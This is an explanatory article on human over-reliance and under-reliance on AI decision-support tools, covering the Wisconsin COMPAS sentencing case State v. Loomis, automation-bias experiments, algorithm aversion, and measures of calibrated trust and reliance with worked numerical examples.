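# Over-reliance on AI decision-support tools, and the claim that AI is only one input among many

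## What it means to call AI one input among many

A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, ranking, match or recommendation to the person who formally makes a decision, such as a judge, doctor, detective, insurance reviewer or military analyst. Organisations that use these tools often defend them with the one-input claim, arguing that the software's output is only one of several things the person weighs, so the person's judgment protects against its errors. Courts use the phrase "one tool", police "investigative lead", an insurer "guide" and an army "tools for analysts", and hospitals make the same claim about software that advises doctors. The main reason to doubt the claim is over-reliance, which means accepting a tool's output when the person's own judgment or a further check would have served better.

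### State v. Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a presentence report, the background file that a corrections agent prepares for a sentencing court. The report included a risk assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS compares a defendant with a reference group and rates the risk of pretrial, general and violent recidivism on three bars, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also included a warning that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes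 to prison.

The prosecutor and Horne both cited the scores anyway as grounds for the sentence. Horne ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" pointed to an extremely high risk of reoffending. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing among other things that a secret formula built on group data had no place in an individual sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court turned him down in July 2016 in *State v. Loomis*. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the court that a judge may consider a COMPAS score within limits. The score may not determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, or be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the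 community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry five written cautions: Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, keeps the method secret; the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals; some studies raise the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk; nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population; and Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

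These limits are harder to apply than they look. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether someone can stay in the community, but may not let it determine whether that person goes to prison. For Loomis those were the same decision, so whether the use was permitted depends on how much the score counted in the judge's mind.

Horne addressed this at a hearing in January 2015. He said he had used the score to corroborate his findings and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The Supreme Court accepted his account and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may well have been right. Loomis had a long record, and his lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But nobody can check Horne's claim, because that would require him to sentence Loomis without having seen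 the score. The claim rests on his own recollection, which he gave almost seventeen months after the sentencing, while deciding whether to reopen a sentence he had imposed himself.

Three years earlier, in *State v. Lamont L. Travis* (2013), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had been less willing to take a judge's word. The sentencing judge had mentioned a five-year mandatory minimum four times at the hearing, though none applied, and later said the mistake had no bearing on the eight-year prison term. The justices held that a judge's later denial of reliance does not settle the matter. They added that once wrong information has formed part of the basis for a sentence, it is irrelevant that other information might have justified it, and they sent the case back for resentencing. Loomis's lawyer, Michael Rosenberg, argued in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2015) that the same reasoning covered COMPAS,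 because no one could separate the score from the proper reasons Horne had given alongside it. The analogy is imperfect, because Travis involved a plain mistake of law, while the court in Loomis never found the score inaccurate or improper to consider. Still, it is hard to see why a judge could report the influence of a risk score more reliably than that of a mandatory minimum.

Transcripts give only limited evidence of how much a judge relied on a score. In the Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *State v. Benjamin J. Burrill* (2014), a judge had told the defendant that COMPAS put his recidivism rate high and that this, among other reasons, was "the reason you are going to prison today". The appeals judges found no proof that the judge had relied on the score, because the remark came after he had given detailed reasons and pronounced the sentence, while he was urging Burrill to join a rehabilitation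 programme. That is a fair reading of the transcript, but the order in which a judge speaks may not be the order in which the judge formed a view. The COMPAS pages were attached to the presentence report, so the judge may have seen the score before deciding on the sentence.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result in Loomis but wrote separately because Bradley's opinion used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, courts may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Most people would recognise the distinction, but an observer can't see it, because a judge who considers the score and a judge who relies on it can make the same remarks and pass the same sentence.

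The phrase "merely one tool available to a court" comes from an earlier case, *State v. Jordan John Samsa*. Hoover (2014), writing for the Wisconsin Court of Appeals, recounted that COMPAS had rated Samsa a low risk and the corrections department had recommended probation with a year in jail. The sentencing judge disagreed and imposed the maximum, five years of confinement and five of supervision. Samsa argued, in effect, that the judge had to follow the score. Hoover replied that COMPAS was merely one tool and that a court could accept parts of it and reject others. There, the phrase described a judge openly overruling a score and giving reasons. In Loomis the judge and the score agreed, and the court used the same words as reassurance that the agreement was harmless.

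The Samsa case is not a clear example of human judgment correcting the tool either, because the judge drew much of his higher risk estimate from another part of the COMPAS report, the bars for treatment needs. According to a report that Samsa filed afterwards, based on training material for the tool, reading those bars without the risk level gives an inaccurate picture of risk.

### When the claim protects anyone

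The one-input claim can be accurate as a description and still protect nobody. A judge may sincerely weigh half a dozen things while a wrong score tips the balance. For the human's judgment to catch the tool's errors, three conditions must hold:

- The reviewer has evidence that the AI did not shape.
- The reviewer gives the output the weight that its reliability earns.
- The reviewer has the time, the authority and the incentive to disagree.

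Independent evidence here means evidence that the AI's output did not influence, either in how it was collected or in how it was read. Loomis's criminal record meets the first condition because it existed before anyone ran COMPAS. The presentence report and the prosecutor's argument are more doubtful, since the agent who wrote the report had used the tool and the prosecutor had cited its scores. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS* page describes a system that informs decisions from arrest through to discharge, so by the time a case reaches a judge, several inputs that look separate may all reflect the same score. The justices in Travis recognised that an error can spread in this way. According to a case note by the Wisconsin State Public Defender (2013), *Wisconsin Supreme Court*, one of their grounds for finding that the error mattered was that everyone's mistaken belief in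 the minimum had skewed the recommendations reaching the judge.

There is an overlap in the other direction too. Northpointe's own guide explains that the risk scores rest largely on criminal history. Loomis's COMPAS report listed twelve arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole. Horne cited that history, then cited the score as reinforcing it. To the extent that a score S is a fixed function of a record H, it adds no information to the record:

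P(reoffends | H, S) = P(reoffends | H)

Suppose a judge reads a defendant's criminal record and puts the odds of reoffending at 2 to 1, or 67%, then sees a high COMPAS score based on the same record. If the judge treats the score as independent evidence that triples the odds, the estimate rises to 6 to 1, or 86%. The judge has then counted the record twice, without learning any new facts about the defendant. The score can still be useful, because COMPAS may weigh a criminal record better than a judge can, and in that case the judge should move towards its estimate.

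The evidence in Bradley's opinion was mixed on how much weight COMPAS deserved by 2016. A New York study found its recidivism scale satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system could not recommend using it on individuals, while a 2010 study there found that the general recidivism scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. An analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, found that the scores wrongly marked black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones, a finding Northpointe disputed. It is not obvious how a trial judge should weigh this evidence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in her concurrence that the Supreme Court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works, and that "few answers were available".

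A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argued that the five cautions would not fix this. They encourage scepticism but don't indicate how far to discount the score, so a judge could as easily discount it too much as too little. The comment also argued that anchoring, the influence of a first-seen value on a later judgment, can lengthen a sentence without the judge noticing. This was a prediction about how judges would behave, and researchers have since tested the Loomis warnings in an experiment. The cautions could not have helped Horne, because the court wrote them three years after he passed sentence.

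A sentencing judge has about as much authority to disagree with an AI's output as any reviewer does. The law gives judges wide discretion, and the judge in Samsa used it. It is less certain that judges have an incentive to disagree. Rosenberg's brief quotes Horne as saying that "we consistently get training to make decisions about prison incarceration versus community supervision" with COMPAS, although the caution in the presentence report advised against that use. The *Harvard Law Review* comment added that some states already required risk assessments at sentencing and that the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state law, endorsed sentencing based on such evidence. Blame is probably also uneven, because a judge who releases someone with a high score has to account for that documented score if the person reoffends, while a judge who follows the score can cite it in defense of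 the decision.

Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not register, and encouraged them to override it when they did. It is harder to establish whether judges depart from the scores. In *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, a thesis using corrections department data and interviews, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) found that COMPAS risk levels may not correspond to sentence length and concluded that judges deviate from them. This is weak evidence against wholesale deference, because sentence length depends heavily on the offence. Scores could change the outcome of many close choices between prison and probation and still correlate poorly with sentence length.

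### Over-reliance, under-reliance and agreement

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contradictory information, or to stop looking for such information. A hospital pharmacist who uses software to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations shows this bias if she gradually stops opening patients' charts because the software is usually right.

The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, the software flags a safe combination and the pharmacist withholds a drug the patient needs. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software didn't prompt them. If the software misses a dangerous combination, the pharmacist might dispense both drugs.

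Over-reliance is broader than automation bias, because people can accept bad output for other reasons, for example because a manager discourages overrides. A pharmacist who accepts a suggested dose when a glance at the patient's weight would have shown it to be far too high has over-relied, whatever her reason. Under-reliance is rejecting output when accepting it would have led to a better result. The pharmacist under-relies if, after a week of false alarms, she dismisses a correct alert and the patient bleeds as a result. The claim that AI is only one input draws attention away from under-reliance, since a person who is free to overrule the software can also do so when it is right.

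Frequent agreement with an AI is not in itself over-reliance. If a tool gives the right answer in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, an ideal reviewer would agree with it 90 times, override its ten mistakes and get all 100 right. A reviewer who overrides ten cases at random also agrees 90 times, but on average spoils nine correct answers and fixes one wrong one. That leaves 82 right, fewer than the 90 they would get by accepting every answer. Because both reviewers agree with the tool equally often, an observer has to know which of its answers were wrong to tell them apart.

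## Why people give a machine's recommendation extra weight

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people often follow a decision-support tool's recommendation even when they are free to overrule it. People may use the output as a shortcut, stop paying attention because the tool is usually right, start from its number and adjust too little, believe that machines are more capable or less biased than humans, or fear being blamed for overriding it. Several of these can affect the same reviewer at once. The explanations have different implications for when people will defer and what would make them defer less.

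| Explanation | People should defer most when | They should defer less when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental shortcut | checking takes effort | the contrary evidence is already in front of them |
| Lapsing attention | the tool has a long run of successes | they have recently seen it fail |
| Anchoring | they see the output before forming a view | they commit to an answer first |
| Belief in machines | they know the advice comes from a machine | they learn the tool's real error rate |
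| Unequal blame | managers question overrides | following a wrong output costs them as much as overriding a right one |

### Shortcuts

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots use cockpit computers. In *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues traced the bias to people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement", or rule of thumb, "for vigilant information seeking and processing". Reading one message takes much less work than reading several instruments, and the message is usually right. On this account, a person can over-rely on a computer without holding any special belief about computers.

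*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. The aid still improved their performance over the whole session.

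The students underrated the aid, estimating that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, so inflated trust is not an obvious explanation for these errors. A person can have a low opinion of a tool and still over-rely on it by not looking at anything else. However, students who thought that following the aid made them more accurate, or relieved them of responsibility, made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66).

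The students who followed wrong instructions might never have looked at the gauges, or might have looked and discounted them. To find out which, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about an aircraft engine, a car or a nuclear reactor. Each question stated how reliable both sources were, for example 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges. Skitka scored each answer +1 for following the computer or −1 for following the gauges, and the averages for the three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. The students showed no overall preference for the computer, so Skitka concluded that those in the simulator had mostly failed to check the gauges.

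That conclusion is reasonable, but the scenarios changed two things at once by showing the students the contrary evidence and telling them exactly how good the computer was. Real users seldom know how good it is, and a belief that computers are usually right could still influence them when they have to guess. The averages also hid differences between students. In the aircraft scenario, the scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

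The car and reactor scenarios suggested another cause, a preference for acting over doing nothing. The average score was +0.36 when the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and the gauges showed no problem, and −0.38 when the gauges pointed to a shutdown and the computer found no problem. Aids in these experiments usually recommend action, so some apparent deference to machines may be a preference for action.

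In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, though it ought to have helped if people fail to check because checking takes effort. Adding the word "Verify" to each message or giving them a second crew member made no significant difference either. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

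### Lapsing attention

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a related problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because a computer controls it better than a person can, then ask a person to check that the computer is working. The paper cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An operator will therefore stop monitoring equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making the operator keep a log may not prevent this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

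Apart from the problem of attention, operators who rarely control the process lose the skill they would need to take over. And if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has no better standard for judging the computer's decisions. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Strauch (2017) reviewed the legacy of Bainbridge's paper more than three decades later in *Ironies of Automation* and found the problems still unresolved.

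The broader point about reliability applies to a judge or a radiologist, but the half-hour limit does not transfer directly, because they handle one case at a time and have to sign each decision. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and argued that attention plays a central role in both poor monitoring and automation bias. They found poor monitoring in experts as well as novices, mainly when other tasks competed for attention, and simple practice did not fix it. Automation bias may not require competing tasks. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a 2017 review that also found it in single tasks such as reading heart traces.

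*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gives more direct evidence from a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check its diagnosis by clicking on tanks, meters and graphs. In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who accepted it had not checked it properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail in training tended to check less. In a later experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that seeing the aid fail affected people more than seeing it succeed.

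They also concluded that people follow wrong advice in three ways: they don't finish checking it, they find contrary evidence and discount it, or they look at the evidence without taking it in. The third is hard to detect when an organisation audits its reviewers, because a computer log can record that someone opened a file but not whether they absorbed it.

Checking less as a tool proves reliable can be reasonable, since checking takes time that a reviewer could spend on harder cases. It becomes over-reliance when the expected harm from a missed error is greater than the benefit of spending that time elsewhere.

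### Anchoring and belief in machines

Anchoring could affect even a diligent reviewer who doesn't particularly trust computers. A doctor who sees a 70% risk score may start from that figure and adjust too little, as she might if a colleague had suggested it. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, doctors who use diagnostic software often anchor on its list of possible diagnoses and treatments. They may also never think of a diagnosis that the list omits.

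An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, found that labelling advice as coming from an AI rather than an expert can make a large difference to whether people follow it. Players in a trust game studied a stranger's past choices, judged whether the stranger would cooperate, and then received advice with one of the two labels. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% chose to cooperate without advice and 44% did so when the AI encouraged it. Expert advice had no significant effect. Anchoring alone is a poor explanation for this result, because the players had already formed a view when the advice arrived and because anchoring should work the same way whether advice comes from a machine or a person.

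The players may have thought an AI was better at the task. Before using either kind of aid, most participants in a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin. People may also think a machine is objective because it does not get tired or hold grudges. Neither experiment separates this belief from a belief in the machine's competence. The distinction matters in practice because evidence that a tool makes many errors should weaken a belief in its competence, but a reviewer who values its impartiality might go on using it.

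### Too little checking or too much trust

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two types by how the reviewer handles contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the reviewer follows the tool without looking at accessible evidence against it. In strong automation bias, the reviewer considers that evidence and follows the tool anyway. They regard weak automation bias as a form of negligence and strong automation bias as misplaced deference.

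In an experiment that illustrates the weak type, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with simulated software. Wrong advice increased their errors, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong. A study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) illustrates the strong type. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they adopted an AI figure that contradicted their own assessment. The change made 29 estimates better and 38 worse.

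The pathologists may have been unsure of their own estimates, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this would not by itself justify deferring to the AI. In their view, trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the tool is for the case at hand, and the user's confidence has no bearing on that. They imagine a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with an irregular income. The officer knows that the scoring software was trained on too few such applicants, but defers to its high-risk rating because it has generally worked well. His uncertainty does not justify deferring, because he has a specific reason to doubt the software in this case.

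The loan example is convincing, but it is less useful for interpreting the pathology result because the officer knew about a relevant flaw, while the pathologists may have been unable to tell which AI figures were wrong. Even an ideal policy of switching to the AI's answer would sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The switches should be judged by whether they helped on balance, and chance alone could easily produce a split of 38 to 29. The trust game is better evidence that some people give a machine more weight than the information in front of them warrants, although it involved guessing about a stranger rather than making a professional decision.

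The results from Skitka's scenarios and the trust game may conflict less than they seem to. The students in the scenarios knew exactly how reliable the computer was and showed no preference for it. If the players in the trust game had no such figure, they had to rely on their general view of AI. People could then both check too little and trust too much, and these problems would need different remedies. Showing contrary evidence on the same screen as the recommendation helps a reviewer who would not have looked for it, but one who would have looked and discounted it also needs to know how often the tool is wrong in similar cases.

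### Unequal blame

A reviewer can also defer without trusting the tool at all. Suppose overriding a correct output brings blame B₁, following a wrong output brings blame B₂, and the reviewer thinks the tool has a probability p of being right. A reviewer who cares only about avoiding blame will follow it whenever

p × B₁ > (1 − p) × B₂

Suppose reviewers are blamed nine times as much for overriding a correct output as for following a wrong one. A reviewer who wants to minimise expected blame will then follow any output with more than a 10% chance of being right, and so may go along with the tool even when fairly sure it is wrong. The same reasoning leads to under-reliance if an organisation punishes people mainly for following bad advice.

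The best evidence for this in Jovchevski and colleagues' paper is a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many of them did not consider risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. The paper also discusses NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk from drugs such as opioids. Doctors who prescribe against its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers", which can damage their reputation and, in the worst case, lead them to lose their licence. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count either case as automation bias, because the deference comes from the institution's incentives, though the result may be the same for a defendant or a patient in pain.

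Making people more accountable does not reliably solve the problem. Mosier and colleagues experimentally varied how accountable pilots were and found no significant effect on their performance. Their later analysis suggested that performance depended instead on whether the pilots felt accountable. The tool may weaken that feeling. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that accountability could erode if computer systems reduce users' sense of moral responsibility. This would fit Skitka's simulator study, in which students who felt that the aid had taken over part of their job made more errors.

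### When people reject algorithms

There is also good evidence of people giving algorithms too little weight. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's future predictions or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

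Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, concluded that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They pointed out that people's supposed distrust of algorithms fits poorly with the fact that they let software choose their routes, films and dates.

How much weight people give an algorithm's recommendation probably depends partly on whether they have seen it make a mistake. Dzindolet's participants had high expectations of automation before they used it, and Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected users more than successes did. People could therefore trust a new tool too much at first and too little after they see it make an error. In many offices, however, reviewers never learn how their cases turned out. A fraud investigator who follows a wrong flag may never find out it was wrong, and so may not have the experience that makes people averse to algorithms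 in the laboratory.

Visible errors cannot fully explain how much weight people give an algorithm's advice. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to algorithms' forecasts, whereas in the trust game only the AI's advice had a significant effect. The weight probably depends on the task and on whom people are comparing the algorithm to.

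Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Allowing such changes can help an organisation whose staff ignore a good tool. However, it can also make people more willing to accept the tool's output. People who say AI is only one input among many present this freedom to adjust the output as a safeguard.

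### What a second confirmation is worth

Deference, whatever its cause, makes a reviewer's agreement less informative. Suppose software searches 1,000 cases for fraud, and 100 of them are fraudulent. It flags 90% of the fraudulent cases and 10% of the honest ones, which gives 90 correct flags and 90 false ones. A flagged case therefore has a 50% chance of being fraudulent. A human reviewer then examines all 180 flagged cases.

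| Reviewer | Correct flags confirmed | False flags confirmed | Chance that a confirmed case is fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has not seen the flag, and agrees with 80% of fraudulent and 20% of honest cases | 72 of 90 | 18 of 90 | 80% |
| Has seen the flag, and agrees with 98% of fraudulent and 70% of honest cases | 88 of 90 | 63 of 90 | 58% |

The odds of fraud start at 1 to 9, and the flag multiplies them by 0.90/0.10 = 9, making them even. The independent reviewer's agreement multiplies them by 0.80/0.20 = 4, giving odds of 4 to 1. The other reviewer's agreement multiplies them by only 0.98/0.70 = 1.4.

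The file records two confirmations whether or not the reviewer judged the case independently. A manager who assumes the confirmations are independent will think the case has an 80% chance of being fraudulent when the real figure is 58%. The reviewer doesn't have to copy every flag for this to happen. A reviewer who copied the flag in five cases out of eight, and judged the other three as well as an independent reviewer does, would raise the probability to only about 57%.

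The reviewer who has seen the flag does miss fewer fraudulent cases, and her disagreements with the flag deserve close attention. A flagged case that she clears has only about a 6% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 20% for one that the independent reviewer clears.

Even when a reviewer is right to defer to the software, her agreement partly repeats the software's recommendation. The same is true of a second reviewer's confirmation if he has seen both the recommendation and the first reviewer's agreement, and of an eyewitness's choice of suspect from a line-up that police built around a software match.

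## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Trust is calibrated when it matches a tool's reliability in the case at hand. Much of the research on calibrated trust starts from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

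Lee and See defined calibration as the overall match between a person's trust in a tool and the tool's abilities. Trusting a tool more than its abilities justify is overtrust, and trusting it less is distrust. They defined resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes good performance from poor, and specificity as whether that trust follows the tool's separate functions and its changes over time.

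Suppose software reads 95% of adults' X-rays correctly and 70% of children's. If a fifth of the patients are children, its overall accuracy is 90%. A doctor who gives every reading 90% trust is right on average, but she trusts the software 20 percentage points too much for children. If the hospital then buys a scanner whose images the software reads badly, she would need to trust it less for those images too, even if she had already learned to adjust for children. An overall accuracy figure from the manufacturer can help her set her average level of trust, but she can't use it to make either adjustment.

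### Trust and reliance

Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the tool. A doctor may trust an alert but have no time to read it. Conversely, some Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment tools that they doubted.

Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor guide to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Behavior can even be the opposite of what a questionnaire suggests. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

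Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. They concluded that trust scores do not measure this. If a hospital or police force surveys its staff and finds healthy scepticism about a tool, it has learned little about whether staff catch the tool's mistakes.

### Measuring reliance case by case

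Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that need each person's answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates their formulas, which in words are:

- Relative AI reliance (R): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (S): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

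A low R is a sign of under-reliance and a low S is a sign of over-reliance. Someone who follows the AI every time has an R of 1 and an S of 0.

Take 100 yes-or-no cases in which the AI is right on 80 and the person, working alone, on 70. Both are right on 58. That leaves 22 cases where only the AI is right, 12 where only the person is right and 8 where both are wrong. If the pair stays right when both are right and stays wrong when both are wrong, then

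accuracy = 58 + 22R + 12S

Now compare a trusting reviewer, who takes most of the AI's advice, with a sceptical one. The fractions of cases are averages.

| | Trusting reviewer | Sceptical reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| S | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| AI errors corrected, out of 12 | 3 | 10.8 |
| Correct AI answers rejected, out of 22 | 2.2 | 11 |
| Accuracy out of 100 | 80.8 | 79.8 |

The sceptical reviewer over-relies far less than the trusting reviewer but makes slightly worse decisions. She corrects almost all of the AI's errors, but she also rejects half of the advice that would have corrected her own mistakes, and there were more cases where the AI could help her than cases where it could harm her. She would have done better to accept every answer and get 80 right. The trusting reviewer accepts three-quarters of the AI errors she could have corrected, but she still beats the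 AI, by less than one case in 100.

This ranking depends on counting every mistake equally. If deferring to a wrong answer does 13% more harm than rejecting a right one, the two reviewers do about equally well, and above that the sceptical one does better. The sceptical reviewer is clearly preferable where a false match could put someone in jail. An organisation therefore has to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is before it can tell whether its staff rely on a tool too much.

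The trade-off between R and S also appears in experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher R than explanations that listed the features behind a prediction, but a lower S than no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide, from 0.3% to 32.9% for the gain in R and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the loss in S, so it is hard to say whether the examples helped on balance.

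Both measures require people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure at least in part. At work, many people who review AI output see it before they form their own answer. If seeing it first anchors their judgment, the experiments may make people look more independent than they would be at work. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used novices, who may have had less reason than professionals to stick to their own answers.

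### Two ways to lose accuracy

R and S score each decision with hindsight. If nothing in the 100 files indicated which of the AI's answers were wrong, the sensible policy would be to follow the AI every time, because it is right more often than the person. S would then be zero, which looks like total over-reliance, even though no reviewer could have done better with the same information.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares a person with an ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker sees the same case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the better one. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. Over-reliance means a level above the ideal decision-maker's, and under-reliance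 means a level below it.

They then split the lost accuracy into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. It is the gap between the ideal score and the best score anyone could get while following the AI in the same share of disagreements as the reviewer. Discrimination loss is the rest, and comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

In the worked example, the person and the AI disagree in 34 cases. If the files contain enough evidence to settle every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 22 of the 34, or 65%, and gets 92 cases right.

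| | Trusting reviewer | Sceptical reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreements in which she follows the AI | 85% | 36% |
| Best possible score at that level | 85.2 | 82.2 |
| Actual score | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| Reliance loss | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| Discrimination loss | 4.4 | 2.4 |

The sceptical reviewer is better at telling good advice from bad, but she rejects so much advice that she loses more than this skill gains her. Telling her how accurate the AI is might help, since she seems to underrate it. The trusting reviewer follows the AI too often, and she also needs information about individual cases, such as a warning that the software does badly on this type of file.

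Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. People working with the AI scored higher than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve scores further, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the gap between their scores and the ideal score came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Guo's team estimated the ideal score from the experiment's own data, which tends to overstate how well anyone could have judged which questions to follow the AI on, but a more conservative estimate led to the same conclusion.

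If the loss is mostly discrimination loss, general advice to be more sceptical will do little good, because people will reject right answers along with wrong ones. A bad remedy can also look effective, because accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgment. In the worked example, a reviewer who ignores the evidence and follows the AI at random in a share f of disagreements gets 70 + 10f cases right, so raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 adds four correct decisions.

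Something like this may explain a result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised people's scores for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

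### When the AI is much better than the person

Keep the person at 70 right out of 100, but let the AI be right on 95, with both right on 68. Only the AI is right on 27 cases and only the person on 2, so

accuracy = 68 + 27R + 2S

A reviewer with an R of 0.9 and an S of 0.5 would have done very well in the earlier example, with 83.8 cases right. Here she gets 93.3 right, fewer than the AI alone, because she corrects one of the AI's errors but replaces 2.7 of its right answers with wrong ones. Even if she kept every right answer of her own, she would have to accept about 93% of the AI's corrections to match it. Her review is still worthwhile if the errors she catches do at least 2.7 times as much harm as the ones she adds. That could be true of a tool whose rare mistakes are disastrous, but it would need evidence.

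Guo and colleagues found such a gap in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from the participants' opinions. A meta-analysis found that human-AI teams do worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

AI and physician accuracy now differ widely in medical diagnosis too, at least in simulation. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

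Microsoft's comparison set the doctors against the system and did not measure how well they would have done together. As a rough estimate, if the doctors were as accurate on the hard cases that the system got wrong as on the others, only the doctor would be right in about 6 cases out of 100, and only the system in about 53. A doctor who never gave up a right answer would then need to accept nearly nine in ten of the system's corrections before the pair did better than the system alone.

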